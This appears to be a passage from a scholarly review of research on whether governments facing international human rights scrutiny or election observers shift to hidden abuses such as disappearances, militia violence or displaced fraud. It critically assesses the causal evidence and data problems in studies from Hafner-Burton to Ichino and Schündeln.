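Payne and Abouharb (2015), in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift*, tested whether parties to the covenant are more likely than other governments to replace ordinary extrajudicial killings with disappearances. This is the standard example of a switch from visible to hidden violations. They found that parties are more likely to do so, according to one of the two authors, writing in The Conversation. In his view, disappearances let such a government deny involvement while taking credit for its better record on killings. Of the published statistical findings, this one comes closest to showing such a switch.

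Switching can be rare among parties even if they are more likely to switch than non-parties. If, to use invented numbers, one in a hundred non-parties and two in a hundred parties switched in a given period, parties would be twice as likely to switch, but 98 percent of them would not have. A difference between the two groups also doesn't show whether disappearances replaced all the killings that stopped or only a few. A government that killed 200 fewer people and made 40 disappear would have switched to some extent, but far fewer people would have died.

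The comparison group is also a problem. By 2015 the great majority of countries had ratified the covenant, and the exceptions included China and Saudi Arabia, whose politics differ in many ways from most parties'. Earlier decades allow a more balanced comparison, since only a third of the country-years in Hafner-Burton's data for 1975 to 2000 fall under the covenant. But annual reports were less detailed then, so a disappearance was more likely to go unrecorded.

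The Conversation also cites a worldwide rise in disappearances. The number of countries with 50 or more cases in a year rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015. Ratification can hardly explain this, since covenant membership barely changed in those three years. Another kind of scrutiny, such as activists documenting abuses on social media, could explain the rise, but so could new wars or better reporting. The worldwide count also doesn't cover killings. It would be evidence of a switch only if open killings fell in the seven additional countries as disappearances rose.

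Several countries with many reported disappearances are parties to the covenant. The Conversation mentions Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan, and cites an Amnesty figure of at least 1,700 disappearances in Egypt since 2015. These reports show that ratification doesn't prevent disappearances, but they are also consistent with the treaty having no effect.

### When the UN names the abuse

In work from 2014 and 2019, Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt addressed one weakness in earlier research by recording which abuses the UN had condemned. They read the resolutions of the Commission on Human Rights and the Human Rights Council and coded shaming separately for killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. They measured the abuses themselves with the Cingranelli-Richards scores. They studied shaming by the UN because, if they had used State Department or Amnesty reports,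 the same source might have supplied both the criticism and the measure of its effect.

Their theory is that condemning a specific abuse raises the penalty for that abuse but also weakens the government, because it publicises discontent with the regime and gives domestic and foreign opponents something to rally around. A leader who feels more threatened finds it harder to give up repression, so he turns to methods that the UN did not name. The theory combines two mechanisms from the earlier model, a higher penalty on one tactic and a greater demand for repression overall.

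They tested the theory with probit models, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether one abuse falls while at least one other rises. Their 2019 article reports that when the UN shames a government for one physical integrity violation, that violation tends to fall and others tend to rise. As many as three others can rise when one falls. The shares of cases in which each of the others rose add up to 131 percent, so on average about 1.3 abuses rose for each one that fell.

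This result is closer to substitution than Hafner-Burton's, because it links condemnation of an abuse to a reduction in that abuse. But the theory doesn't require the replacement to be hidden. Any of the four abuses can replace any of the other three, so there are twelve possible substitutions. If we count killing and political imprisonment as relatively visible, and torture and disappearance as relatively hidden, only four of the twelve run from visible to hidden. Another four run the other way, as when a government stops making dissidents disappear and puts them in ordinary prisons instead, so their families know where they are and lawyers can ask to see them.

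As examples of possible substitutions, the two researchers mention a fall in killing with a rise in torture, and a fall in disappearances with a rise in imprisonment. The first is a shift from a more visible abuse to a less visible one, and the second is a shift in the opposite direction. A finding that "other abuses rise" would include both, so it supports the claim that governments switch to hidden abuses only if the rises are concentrated in torture and disappearance, and only for governments that began with the visible abuses.

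UN resolutions also seldom condemn only one type of abuse. Among country-years in which the UN shamed a government for physical integrity violations, only 17 percent involved a single type. If a resolution denounces both killing and torture, and killing then falls while torture rises, the government has not switched to an abuse its critics were ignoring. It may have judged torture easier to deny, lacked control over its prison guards, or responded to events unrelated to the UN. The country-years with only one condemned type allow a cleaner test, but the countries involved may be unusual.

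The direction of selection bias is also open to dispute. The UN tends to shame governments whose records are getting worse, and these are the least likely to change. Conrad and DeMeritt argue that this makes it harder for a study to find any effect, so their estimates should, if anything, be too small. That may be right for governments with a long record of abuse, but a sudden peak in abuse could make the estimates too large. Suppose soldiers kill hundreds of protesters during one exceptional month, and the UN condemns the government. Killings would probably fall the following year even without a resolution. If the police spent that year arresting the protest leaders, the data would show the condemned abuse falling and another rising, just as they would if the UN had caused a switch.

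The scores have only three levels for each abuse, so a government that already tortures frequently cannot receive a worse score for torture, however many more people it tortures. Substitution will therefore tend to show up in countries with middling records and go undetected in those with the worst. A small change near the boundary between two levels can also move a score by a full level. The two researchers acknowledge that the scores measure reported rather than actual abuse, and they control for time to account for part of the error. Their results hold when they control for national income, but they hesitate to call the relationship between shaming and substitution causal and describe it as a correlation.

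### Leaving the violence to militias

A government can also get someone else to commit the same kind of violence. Sabine Carey, Michael Colaresi and Neil Mitchell (2015) identified more than 200 informal links between governments and militias around the world, in peacetime as well as in civil wars. In an informal link, the government neither creates the militia by law nor officially acknowledges it, which makes it easier to deny responsibility for what the members do.

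The three researchers expected militias to be useful to governments that had to answer to others, and not only as cheap manpower where the army was weak or stretched. They found that informal links were especially likely in weak democracies, where leaders face elections but few other checks, and in countries that receive aid from democracies. The link with aid was stronger where donors would find it harder to monitor the recipient. This fits the switching rule fairly well, because these governments have something to lose if outsiders attribute the violence to them, and a distant or busy donor is less likely to do so.

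An association between militias and weak democracy or foreign aid shows which countries have militias, not what their governments did after criticism. Demonstrating a switch would require evidence that soldiers committed fewer killings and militias committed more once a donor or a journalist started paying attention. Weak democracies may also have many militias because local politicians raise them for their own purposes and the national government cannot disband them. Aid may go to countries that already have armed groups.

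Hafner-Burton's study includes a rough check on whether governments handed their violence to militias after shaming. She replaced her main terror score with one that is based on Amnesty's annual reports and also counts abuses by people outside the state. If governments had simply shifted their violence to militias, a score limited to the state's own agents might improve while the broader one did not. She found similar results with both. The check would miss a smaller shift, and scorers may already blame the state for what a well-known pro-government militia does.

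These studies provide almost no evidence about changes in technique or location. The annual scores have a single category for torture, and abuse that moves from the capital to a remote province still counts toward the same national total if anyone reports it.

| Study | Kind of scrutiny | What the researchers found | Route it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | Publicity by Amnesty, the press and the UN | Slightly more terror; political rights mostly unchanged or better; no fall in killings | Type of abuse, but not from visible to hidden |
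| Lupu | Ratification of the covenant, enforced by domestic courts | Courts need evidence as well as independence to enforce a treaty | Type of abuse; explains an incentive to choose disappearance |
| Payne and Abouharb | Ratification of the covenant | Parties are more likely to shift from killings to disappearances | Type of abuse, from visible to hidden |
| Conrad and DeMeritt | UN resolutions, coded by abuse | The condemned abuse tends to fall while others rise | Type of abuse, in either direction |
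| Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell | Elections and democratic aid donors | Weak democracies and aid recipients are more likely to have informal militia links | Agent |

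## Whether the statistics show switching: causal tests and missing data

In several of the studies in the last section, researchers estimate how scrutiny affects one right and, separately, how it affects another. If the first improves and the second gets worse, they suggest that governments may have substituted one abuse for another. Strezhnev and colleagues argue that two such results don't establish substitution, even if both are correct. The data are also a problem, because annual reports miss much of the abuse that governments hide, and the share they miss changes from year to year.

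### The causal path that substitution requires

Let A stand for the scrutiny, M for the score on the right that critics target, and Y for the score on the other right, where higher scores mean more respect. Substitution requires that A raises M and that the rise in M then lowers Y, as when a government frees its jailed dissidents and then has them abducted.

But A can also affect Y without going through M. A UN resolution might enrage a president so much that he lifts restraints on his secret police. Disappearances then rise whether or not he releases any prisoners. If he happens to release some as well, M improves and Y worsens, just as they would under substitution.

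If the effects are linear, they add up like this:

total effect of A on Y = ρ + (a × s)

Here a is the effect of scrutiny on the targeted right, s is the effect of the targeted right on the other right, and ρ is the direct effect of scrutiny on the other right. Under substitution, a is positive and s is negative. The usual pair of regressions estimates a and the total effect of scrutiny on the other right, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, ρ and s. A researcher who concludes that s is negative has assumed, usually without mentioning it, that ρ is zero or at least not very negative.

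Randomly assigning scrutiny wouldn't remove this difficulty, because improvement on M still wouldn't be randomly assigned. A new interior minister might, for his own reasons, release prisoners and bring back the death squads in the same month. M and Y would then move in opposite directions without either causing the other.

The two estimates are also averages, possibly over different countries. Scrutiny might lead some governments to free prisoners and others to abduct more people. The averages would then show one right improving and the other declining, even though no government had done both.

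### Subtracting an assumed direct effect

Because ρ can't be estimated from the data, Strezhnev and colleagues propose trying a range of values for it. For each value, they subtract ρA from Y to remove the direct effect. To estimate s, they first predict M from scrutiny and the control variables, then measure how the adjusted Y changes with the predicted M. This is the instrumental-variables method that Hafner-Burton used, except that the instrument is scrutiny.

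In the simplest case, the calculation reduces to s = (total effect − ρ) / a. Suppose that scrutiny raises M by 0.06 points and lowers Y by 0.05, which are the rounded estimates from one of the two reanalyses. The implied value of s depends heavily on ρ:

| Assumed direct effect on Y (ρ) | Left for the path through M | Implied effect of M on Y (s) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
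| 0 | −0.05 | −0.83 |
| +0.05 | −0.10 | −1.67 |

If scrutiny directly worsens Y by 0.05, substitution explains none of the observed decline. If scrutiny directly improves Y, substitution must have offset that improvement and also caused the decline.

The analyst still has to judge which values of ρ are believable. The three researchers suggest starting with the effect of scrutiny on the right it targets, measured in standard deviations so that different scores are comparable. Critics would normally expect to have the most influence on the abuse they criticise, so a direct effect on another abuse is unlikely to be larger. The researchers present this as a starting point for argument and warn against applying it mechanically.

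### The shaming result

Hafner-Burton used different years for her two outcomes because the political rights scores begin earlier than the terror scores. Strezhnev and colleagues limited both to the period from 1984 to 2001. They also restored country-years that had dropped out because population figures were missing, which gave them 2,173 country-years in 140 countries instead of 1,828. They focused on Amnesty's publicity, the measure behind her strongest results.

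Political rights improved slightly after more publicity from Amnesty, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The rise in terror was not significant either when the model included three earlier years of terror, as in the original. It became significant only when the model included a single earlier year.

The number of earlier years included in a model matters because of how Amnesty chooses its targets. One country's terror score might rise from 2 to 3 to 4 over three years while another's stays at 4. A model with one earlier year can't distinguish them, but Amnesty's researchers know that the first country is deteriorating and probably write more about it. If its score then rises to 5, the model's estimate of the effect of Amnesty's publicity will wrongly include an increase that was already under way. A model with three earlier years is more believable because it compares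 the first country with others on the same course.

They went no further with this case. Calculating s requires dividing by a, so when a is close to zero, s can be almost any number. Also, if shaming didn't improve political rights, governments had no improvement to offset.

Their reanalysis does not prove that shaming has no effect on terror. The original estimate was small, and a small estimate can gain or lose significance when the sample changes a little. The measure of publicity is also odd. Hafner-Burton entered country-years with no Amnesty documents as 0.1 to take logarithms, so a country's first document in a year counts for as much as an increase from one to ten.

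### The treaty result

Lupu found that parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights did better on several civil rights but worse on disappearances. He tentatively suggested that governments that found it harder to restrict speech and association might turn to harsher methods whose evidence is easier to hide.

After minor corrections, Strezhnev and colleagues had 2,155 country-years from 144 countries between 1982 and 1999. Parties to the covenant scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower (worse) on disappearances. Both differences were significant, but the gains in free speech and religious freedom that Lupu had reported were no longer significant.

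Both scores run from 0 to 2, so these differences are small. They would result if six in every hundred country-years under the covenant scored one level higher on association and five in every hundred scored one level lower on disappearances. The averages don't show whether the same countries account for both differences.

If ratification has no direct effect on disappearances, the assumption most favourable to a simple reading of the two results, then the implied link between freedom of association and disappearances is negative but not significant (p = 0.177). If ratification directly worsens disappearances, the link shrinks toward zero or becomes positive. The negative link would be significant only if ratification directly improved the disappearance score by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is larger than its effect on freedom of association in the same units.

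An effect that large also fits badly with the theory of hiding. In the switching model, scrutiny discourages hidden abuse somewhat, because outsiders sometimes detect it, so a positive ρ is reasonable. But governments switch to disappearances because outsiders seldom prove them, so it would be odd for a treaty to deter disappearances more than it protects political parties and trade unions, whose closure anyone can document. Lupu himself expected the covenant to have little effect on abuses that are hard to prove in court.

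### How much a weak test can rule out

A defender of the original findings could correctly reply that p = 0.177 is not evidence of no substitution. Strezhnev and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses statistical power, since it turns two significant estimates into a non-significant one. The covenant is also a weak instrument. Its F-statistic (unrelated to the penalty F) measures how well ratification predicts association rights. The value is 5.21, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

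Based on the rounded figures, s is about −0.83 with a p-value of 0.177, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to +0.4. At the lower end, a one-level gain in association rights would worsen disappearances by two levels, the full length of the scale. At the upper end, it would slightly reduce disappearances. A test this imprecise would often miss substitution that had occurred.

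The three researchers nonetheless conclude that selection or some other mechanism is far more likely than substitution to explain why rights deteriorate. They give good reasons to suspect selection but don't estimate how much of the decline it explains, so "far more likely" is their judgment. Their narrower conclusion, that these two studies don't establish substitution, is much better supported. The burden of proof is on those who claim that a treaty led governments to make people disappear, and a wide confidence interval is not evidence for that claim.

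They did not re-estimate Payne and Abouharb's finding on killings and disappearances, or Conrad and DeMeritt's on UN resolutions. Conrad and DeMeritt's 2019 design avoids one of the objections because it counts only cases in which one abuse falls and another rises in the same country. But it doesn't separate substitution from a direct effect, and their theory includes a direct effect in which condemnation strengthens a leader's opponents and makes him more inclined to repress.

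### Critics go where things are getting worse

Selection is a problem for any study of shaming. Strezhnev and colleagues cite Hannah Arendt, who observed before international shaming was common that dictators often increase repression when someone challenges their rule. The same challenge also attracts journalists, so abuse rises after the criticism but would have risen without it.

Critics also choose their targets for reasons other than abuse. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) studied how much Amnesty published about each of 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. Besides human rights conditions, they considered state power, foreign aid, civil society, media prominence and Amnesty's habit of building on its earlier publications. Some of these factors could also affect which abuses a government commits. For example, a strong civil society supplies Amnesty with information and may also provoke the secret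 police. If a model leaves out such a factor, its effects on abuse can be mistaken for effects of Amnesty's reporting.

Selection could also make scrutiny appear to cause substitution when it doesn't. For instance, police facing an uprising might turn from jailing to abduction because the prisons are full, just as foreign critics arrive. To tell this apart from switching, a researcher needs scrutiny that arises for reasons unrelated to events in the country. The UPR provides this, because a lottery helped set the order in which it reviewed governments.

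Another reason for doubt is that abusive governments tend to commit several kinds of abuse at once. In *Measuring Mutual Dependence between State Repressive Actions* (2014), Christopher Fariss and Keith Schnakenberg used network analysis and found that violations of different rights are mostly strongly complementary. Substitution was the exception, though it was occasionally substantial. *The diversity of repression*, a study of event data, similarly found that more repressive states use a wider range of tactics instead of specialising in the most coercive ones.

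These patterns make wholesale switching less plausible as a general rule, but they don't exclude it in particular cases. Fariss and Schnakenberg described how abuses vary together but did not estimate whether one causes another. As in the switching model, an uprising can increase several abuses at once, even if governments substitute one for another. Reporting may add to the pattern. When a human rights group opens an office in a country, its staff document killings, torture and disappearances at the same time, so recorded cases of all three would rise together even if none had become more common.

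### Two errors that point in opposite directions

Hidden abuse is hard to record, so the scores will tend to understate any switch. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Guatemala. Experts knew during the civil war that the national police made dissidents disappear, but the extent became clear only years later, through a UN-mandated commission and the discovery of classified police files. A researcher using reports from the time would have underestimated the disappearances and any shift toward them. Very closed countries may have no score at all. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which surveys people who monitor abuses, has no ratings for Russia or Iran.

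Better reporting causes the opposite error. Suppose a government makes 100 people disappear every year, and local groups document 10 of them. The UN condemns the government for killings, foreign donors pay for more investigators, and the groups now document 40 disappearances a year. If killings fall in the meantime, the government will appear to have switched from killings to disappearances, because recorded disappearances have quadrupled even though the actual number hasn't changed.

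In the sensitivity analysis, this is a negative direct effect, because scrutiny lowers the recorded score for Y by improving the records, not through M. If ratification of the covenant led to better documentation of disappearances, that improvement could account for the whole 0.05 drop in the treaty result.

Clark and Sikkink (2013), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, found signs of such changes in the annual reports and in the two main sets of scores based on them, the Cingranelli-Richards data and the Political Terror Scale. For Latin America, they could compare the scores with what truth commissions had established. They advise extra caution when using summary scores to infer change over time. David Richards, who co-founded the Cingranelli-Richards data, disputed their argument. Clark and Sikkink (2016), in *Response to David L. Richards*, discuss his points about how a report's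 length relates to its score, whether the Latin American cases are good illustrations, and what the worldwide averages show.

Christopher Fariss raised a related problem in 2014. Titova and colleagues summarise it as the possibility that the people who write and score the reports change their standards for what counts as repression. A police beating that nobody would have mentioned in 1980 might count as torture thirty years later. If so, the scores can stay flat while conduct improves, and the title of Fariss's article says that respect for human rights has improved over time. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov, who both work on the CIRIGHTS scores, questioned this in 2018, and Fariss defended it the following year.

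Stricter standards are less of a problem for studies of switching than for studies of world trends. Hafner-Burton and Lupu both included year effects, which remove worldwide changes. Year effects can't remove a change concentrated in the countries under scrutiny, or one that affects hidden abuses more than open ones. Both are likely, because scrutiny brings investigators, who add the most information where the least was known before.

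The two errors don't cancel, because undercounting is probably the larger one while a government fully controls its territory, and better reporting is probably the larger one after it has let investigators in. The annual scores don't record how many investigators were at work or how freely they could travel.

### Punishing the people who report

A government can also affect the reports by frightening the people who supply them. ISHR (2026), a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, describes governments using laws to criminalise defenders' work and bringing arbitrary legal proceedings to obstruct it. According to Global Issues' *Human rights* (2022), a UN report found that in the year to April 2022, people in 42 countries suffered reprisals or intimidation for cooperating with the UN on human rights. Some governments detained them, and others put them under surveillance.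 The United Nations reports that, at three consecutive sessions of the Human Rights Council, member states raised concerns about reprisals connected with the UPR.

Complaints can make reprisals easier. When UN experts write publicly to a government about a case, they usually name the victims and often the groups that spoke for them, so the government learns whom to punish.

Reprisals do not necessarily count as substitution, because a government can carry them out without reducing the original abuse. In the switching model, reprisals lower the chance of detection for both visible and hidden abuse. If intimidation cuts these chances by three quarters in the worked example, to 0.2 for visible abuse and 0.05 for hidden abuse, a visible abuse has a full cost of 3 and a hidden one 3.25. The government then returns to open killing and commits 70 abuses instead of 60, and outsiders detect only 14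 of the 70. A government that can silence witnesses may therefore have little need to hide its abuses.

When a government succeeds in intimidating people into silence, its annual scores appear to improve on every right at once. Counts of reprisals have the same weakness. Global Issues lists self-censorship among the trends in the UN report, and a group too afraid to contact the UN makes no complaint and suffers no recorded reprisal. A country could therefore drop off the report's list either because its government had stopped threatening people or because its threats had silenced them.

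### Estimating concealed repression from public opinion

Titova and colleagues try to compensate for the missing reports by inferring hidden repression from what researchers can observe. They use a disclosure game, a model in which one side decides what to reveal and the other draws conclusions from both what is revealed and what is withheld.

The players are activists, a government and the public. Activists decide whether to organise. If they do, the government either concedes to their demands or represses them, and it can conceal the repression, which by itself lowers its payoff. The public then decides whether to protest. It doesn't know whether activists have organised, or whether their success would help or harm ordinary people. Concealing repression keeps the public unsure, whereas open repression reveals that a challenge exists and that a protest could succeed.

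In the model, visible repression can mislead an observer because it can move in the opposite direction from total repression. When concealment gets easier, the government hides more of its repression and also finds repression more attractive, so the total rises while the visible part falls. When concealment gets harder, for instance because investigators improve faster than the secret police, total repression can fall while the visible part rises. A donor who rewarded governments for a decline in visible repression would then be rewarding those whose total repression had risen.

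They use data from Brazil under military rule, from 1964 to 1979, as evidence that open and hidden repression can move in opposite directions. They measure hidden repression by the yearly number of political killings, which a truth commission published in 2014, and open repression by the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that censors banned. The correlation is −0.45, significant only at the 10 percent level. This is modest support, because the data cover at most sixteen years and censorship stands in for all open repression. The military presidents may simply have had different policies on books and on killing.

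To estimate the hidden part, the method relies on a feature of the model's solution. The government never concedes to activists whose success would harm the public, so it represses all of them, either openly or in secret. If researchers know how many harmful activists organised and how many suffered open repression, the rest must have suffered it secretly. The government conceals repression of beneficial activists at the same rate, which gives the total:

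concealed repression = m − V × (1 − q′) / (1 − q)

Here m is the probability that activists organise, V is the probability of open repression, and q and q′ are the public's beliefs that the activists are beneficial, before and after it sees repression. Researchers can get q and q′ from surveys and V from news reports. But they can't observe m, because activists who stay at home out of fear don't appear in any record.

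Titova and colleagues therefore add the activists whom fear deters to those whom the government represses. In the combined index, m drops out:

R = 1 − V × (q − q′) / (1 − q)

They calculated R for Russia for each month from 2020 to 2025. They measured q and q′ as approval of the opposition in successive monthly polls by VCIOM, a Russian polling firm whose ties to the government they acknowledge. They measured V as the share of days with at least one reported attack on civilians by state forces. V tended to rise over the period but was below half in every month, while R stayed close to its maximum of 1. They interpret this as a sign that the lower visible repression of the early years, especially before the invasion of Ukraine, may have coincided with more concealed repression.

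The arithmetic suggests a less interesting explanation, which is that R is almost guaranteed to be near its maximum, whatever the government is hiding. In an invented example, approval of the opposition falls from 30 to 27 percent in a month when state forces attack civilians on a fifth of the days, and R is 0.99. Even if approval fell from 30 percent to zero and attacks occurred on half the days, R would fall only to 0.79. Opinion polls rarely move that much in a month, and when approval rises, the researchers cap R at 1.

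R also can't distinguish secret repression from fear. With the same invented figures, R is 0.99 whether activists organise with a probability of 0.9 or 0.25. At 0.9, the formula puts concealed repression at 0.69, and the government is secretly repressing most of the activists who organise. At 0.25, concealed repression is only 0.04, and most potential activists never organise.

The researchers call the Russian estimates a proof of concept, and the estimates should not count as a measurement of hidden abuse. The audience in the model is the country's own public, so the estimates also don't concern a response to foreign critics. If the researchers' reading of the Russian figures is right, repression shifted from concealed toward open between 2020 and 2025.

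## Studies in which monitoring was assigned by lottery or schedule

A comparison between countries that critics single out and countries they leave alone mixes two quantities:

observed difference in abuse = effect of scrutiny + difference that would have existed anyway

When critics choose their own targets, the governments they choose would probably have been more abusive than others even without scrutiny. If a lottery sets the order instead, governments monitored this year are on average no more abusive than those monitored next year, even in ways that nobody can measure, such as a president's private plans. A fixed timetable works almost as well if it is unrelated to governments' conduct.

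Random assignment doesn't make hidden abuse easier to record, so these studies can detect only the responses their researchers found a way to measure.

### The lottery for UN reviews

On 21 September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to set the order of its first Universal Periodic Reviews. It later fixed that order for every following round, so a government can't choose a quiet year for its review. In an August 2025 paper, Schmidt compares governments under review in a given year with those reviewed in other years.

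The draw wasn't completely random. The Council drew separately within each regional group, so that every session had a set mix of regions. Fifty-six states had a fixed year because current and incoming Council members had to face review in the last year of their terms. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and the Council moved Haiti to the end of the first round after the 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that none of this depended on how governments treated their citizens, and the two groups do look alike. The largest difference he found between them, in population, was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

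His data cover all UN members from 2008 to 2020. For each country and year, he recorded whether the government granted an amnesty to political opponents, created a truth commission, or began prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses after a year without such prosecutions. He then estimated:

outcome = country effect + year effect + τ × review + control variables + error

Here τ is the effect of being under review that year. With the country effect included, the model compares each government mainly with itself in other years.

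The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the raw percentages. It treats every country-year as independent, which Schmidt's model does not.

| Action by the government | Years without review | Review years | Difference, with rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for opposition figures | 2.43% | 4.44% | +2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0) |
| New prosecutions of officials | 13.5% | 18.2% | +4.7 points (0.9 to 8.6) |
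| New truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% | −1.3 points (−2.0 to −0.6) |

These numbers are small. Review years had about 21 opposition amnesties, compared with about 11 expected from the rate in other years, and one truth commission, compared with about seven expected. If reviews made no difference, the chance of so few commissions in review years would be about 1 in 100. Amnesties for officials who had committed abuses were also rarer in review years, but there were only about a dozen in the whole period.

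As a further check, Schmidt simulated the lottery 10,000 times and compared the real estimates with those from the simulated draws. He did this once with the 56 Council members' dates free to vary and once with those dates fixed. The result for opposition amnesties was robust in both versions. The results for prosecutions and truth commissions were robust when the dates could vary but less robust when they were fixed.

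Schmidt uses opposition amnesties to measure releases of political prisoners, but an amnesty is a policy, not a count of people freed. Pakistan's amnesty before its 2012 review, for example, covered rebels in Balochistan province. His most direct example of a release is Israel, which skipped its review in January 2013 and appeared that October. Its delegation announced that a group of Palestinian prisoners would go free that night, and states including China, Egypt and Libya welcomed the news while calling for more releases. But Israel had agreed, with American help, to release prisoners as a confidence-building measure, so the review may have affected the timing more than the decision.

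Schmidt found that reviews had no measurable effect on overall respect for human rights, on torture or on political killings. Like Hafner-Burton, he points to leaders' limited control over their own police. Officers who torture on vague orders protect themselves from oversight, and some abuse results from poor training or overloaded courts. Schmidt didn't test disappearances separately, so he could have missed a switch from killings to disappearances.

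Every country is eventually reviewed, so the comparison group in this lottery consists of governments that are between reviews. If the prospect of a review restrains all governments all the time, or makes them all more secretive, comparing the two groups will not reveal that effect.

### Weak courts and quick decisions

Schmidt expected the strongest reactions where the executive can act without much interference from judges. Such an executive can free opponents or drop plans for an inquiry at short notice. To test this, he used an index of judicial constraints on the executive from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates political institutions.

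The effects on opposition amnesties and truth commissions were largest where courts were weakest, and he found no sign of either effect where courts were strong. Prosecutions of officials increased at intermediate levels of court strength, which range from Saudi Arabia in 2013 to Kenya in 2010. They also increased in countries with the strongest courts, which his theory didn't predict. The lottery assigned reviews but not the strength of courts, and countries with weak courts differ from others in many ways, so weak courts may not be why they react more. The patterns for amnesties and prosecutions were also less certain when he fixed the 56 members' dates.

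This finding matters for switching because it identifies governments that can change their visible conduct on a schedule. Domestic judges in these countries are also the least likely to uncover hidden abuse. But Schmidt found only that these governments changed their accountability measures, and a ruler who can order an amnesty may still be unable to make his security service change its methods.

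### Is a missing truth commission a switch?

In Schmidt's view, governments avoid truth commissions to keep damaging evidence hidden. This is compatible with the rise in prosecutions, because a prosecutor can limit a trial to one officer and one crime, while a truth commission may search archives and interview thousands of people, and nobody knows beforehand what it will find.

A less suspicious explanation is that reviewers hardly ever ask for truth commissions. In the first two rounds, only six comments mentioned one, compared with 503 that mentioned impunity. Governments may have done what their critics asked for. This explains why governments gained little by creating a commission, but it explains less well why they created fewer than in other years.

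Some may only have postponed the announcement. Schmidt found no changes in the three years before and after a review, but with so few commissions he could easily have missed a delay. Six postponed commissions spread over the following three years would raise the yearly count from seven to about nine.

Whichever explanation is right, a government that avoids an inquiry is protecting old secrets, often those of an earlier regime, and not substituting one abuse for another. Avoiding an inquiry is indirectly connected with switching, because truth commissions are one way disappearances eventually come to light. An officer who expects no inquiry has less reason to fear that the bodies will be found. In the switching model, the chance of detecting hidden abuse (p_h) stays low, which makes a later switch more attractive. Schmidt's data contain no evidence that anyone took advantage of this.

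### Voter registration in Ghana

A UN review covers a whole country, so a government can't escape it by moving an abuse to another province. Election observers can watch only a few places at a time, and researchers in Ghana assigned observers by lottery to find out what happened in the places without them.

Before the 2008 election, Ghana's Electoral Commission expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. The provisional register then had more names than the country had adults, according to population estimates. Extra names helped the parties because supporters could vote more than once without producing an impossible turnout. Ghana had no national identity card, and party agents drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses. The winner of the presidential run-off led by fewer than 50,000 votes.

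For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln (2012) worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups to assign observers at random. They sorted 39 constituencies into groups of three with similar past results and randomly chose one from each group to receive observers. Within those 13 constituencies, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas (subdivisions of a constituency), where observers visited registration centres unannounced.

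The two draws let the researchers separate an observer's effect on the place visited from the effects on neighbouring places and on the whole constituency. They measured growth in registered voters from 2004 to 2008, which averaged about 26 percent. The table gives their main estimates, relative to areas in constituencies that received no observers.

| Electoral area | Difference in registration growth |
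|---|---|
| Has an observer, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 points |
| Has an observer, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 points |
| No observer, no observed area within 5 km | −4.1 points |
| No observer, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 points |

Observers seem to have discouraged irregular registration, lowering registration growth by 4.1 points across the whole constituency (p = 0.086) and by a further 3.5 points in the areas they visited. But each observed area within 5 km of an unobserved one added 2.7 points to registration growth there. This looks like displacement, with party agents taking their supporters to a nearby registration centre.

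Ichino and Schündeln don't report the share displaced, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. The average unobserved area in these constituencies had 0.84 observed areas within 5 km, which would add 2.3 points to its registration growth. That offsets a little over half of the constituency-wide deterrent effect. Observed areas between 5 and 10 km away may have added another 1.5 points, bringing the offset to about nine tenths, though the estimate for that distance isn't statistically significant. The researchers calculate that the 13 constituencies still had about 4,600 fewer registrations than they would have had without observers.

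Registration growth is only an indirect measure of cheating. Observers might have made election officials stricter, or made nervous citizens more willing to register. The researchers surveyed officials to check the first possibility. About 60 percent of those who reported an observer in their area said that staff had asked for identification, compared with 56 percent of those who reported none. Neither explanation accounts for the extra growth in neighboring areas.

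### Fraud and intimidation on election day

Four years later, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, studied polling stations during Ghana's presidential election. They sampled 2,310 stations in 60 constituencies and randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 percent of its sampled stations. Each observer stayed at one station from opening until the end of the count, so party workers had plenty of time to phone one another about which stations to avoid.

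The researchers used turnout as a sign of fraud, reasoning that a randomly placed observer shouldn't change how many people honestly vote. Turnout was 4.5 percentage points lower at stations with observers (95 percent interval 0.1 to 8). The share of stations with suspiciously high turnout for their constituency was 3.3 or 4.7 points lower, depending on the definition. Intimidation was 7 points less common (2.7 to 11), but this estimate is less certain than it looks because observers reported on their own stations, while party agents and polling officials reported on the others.

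Asunka and colleagues measured displacement by comparing only stations without observers, so all the reports came from the same kinds of people. In constituencies where the previous presidential contest had been close, intimidation at these stations was 24.3 percentage points more common when observers covered 50 percent of the sample than when they covered 30 percent, and 9.8 points more common when they covered 80 percent. In party strongholds, it was 11 points less common at 50 percent coverage and 12.3 points less common at 80 percent than at 30 percent.

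The drop from 24.3 to 9.8 points is puzzling because the researchers assume that parties have to move more of their activity as the number of observers grows, which would make the second figure larger. Both estimates are statistically significant. In the close constituencies, adding observers didn't change the overall level of intimidation, which suggests that displacement offset most or all of the reduction at observed stations. Across all 60 constituencies, adding observers reduced both fraud and intimidation.

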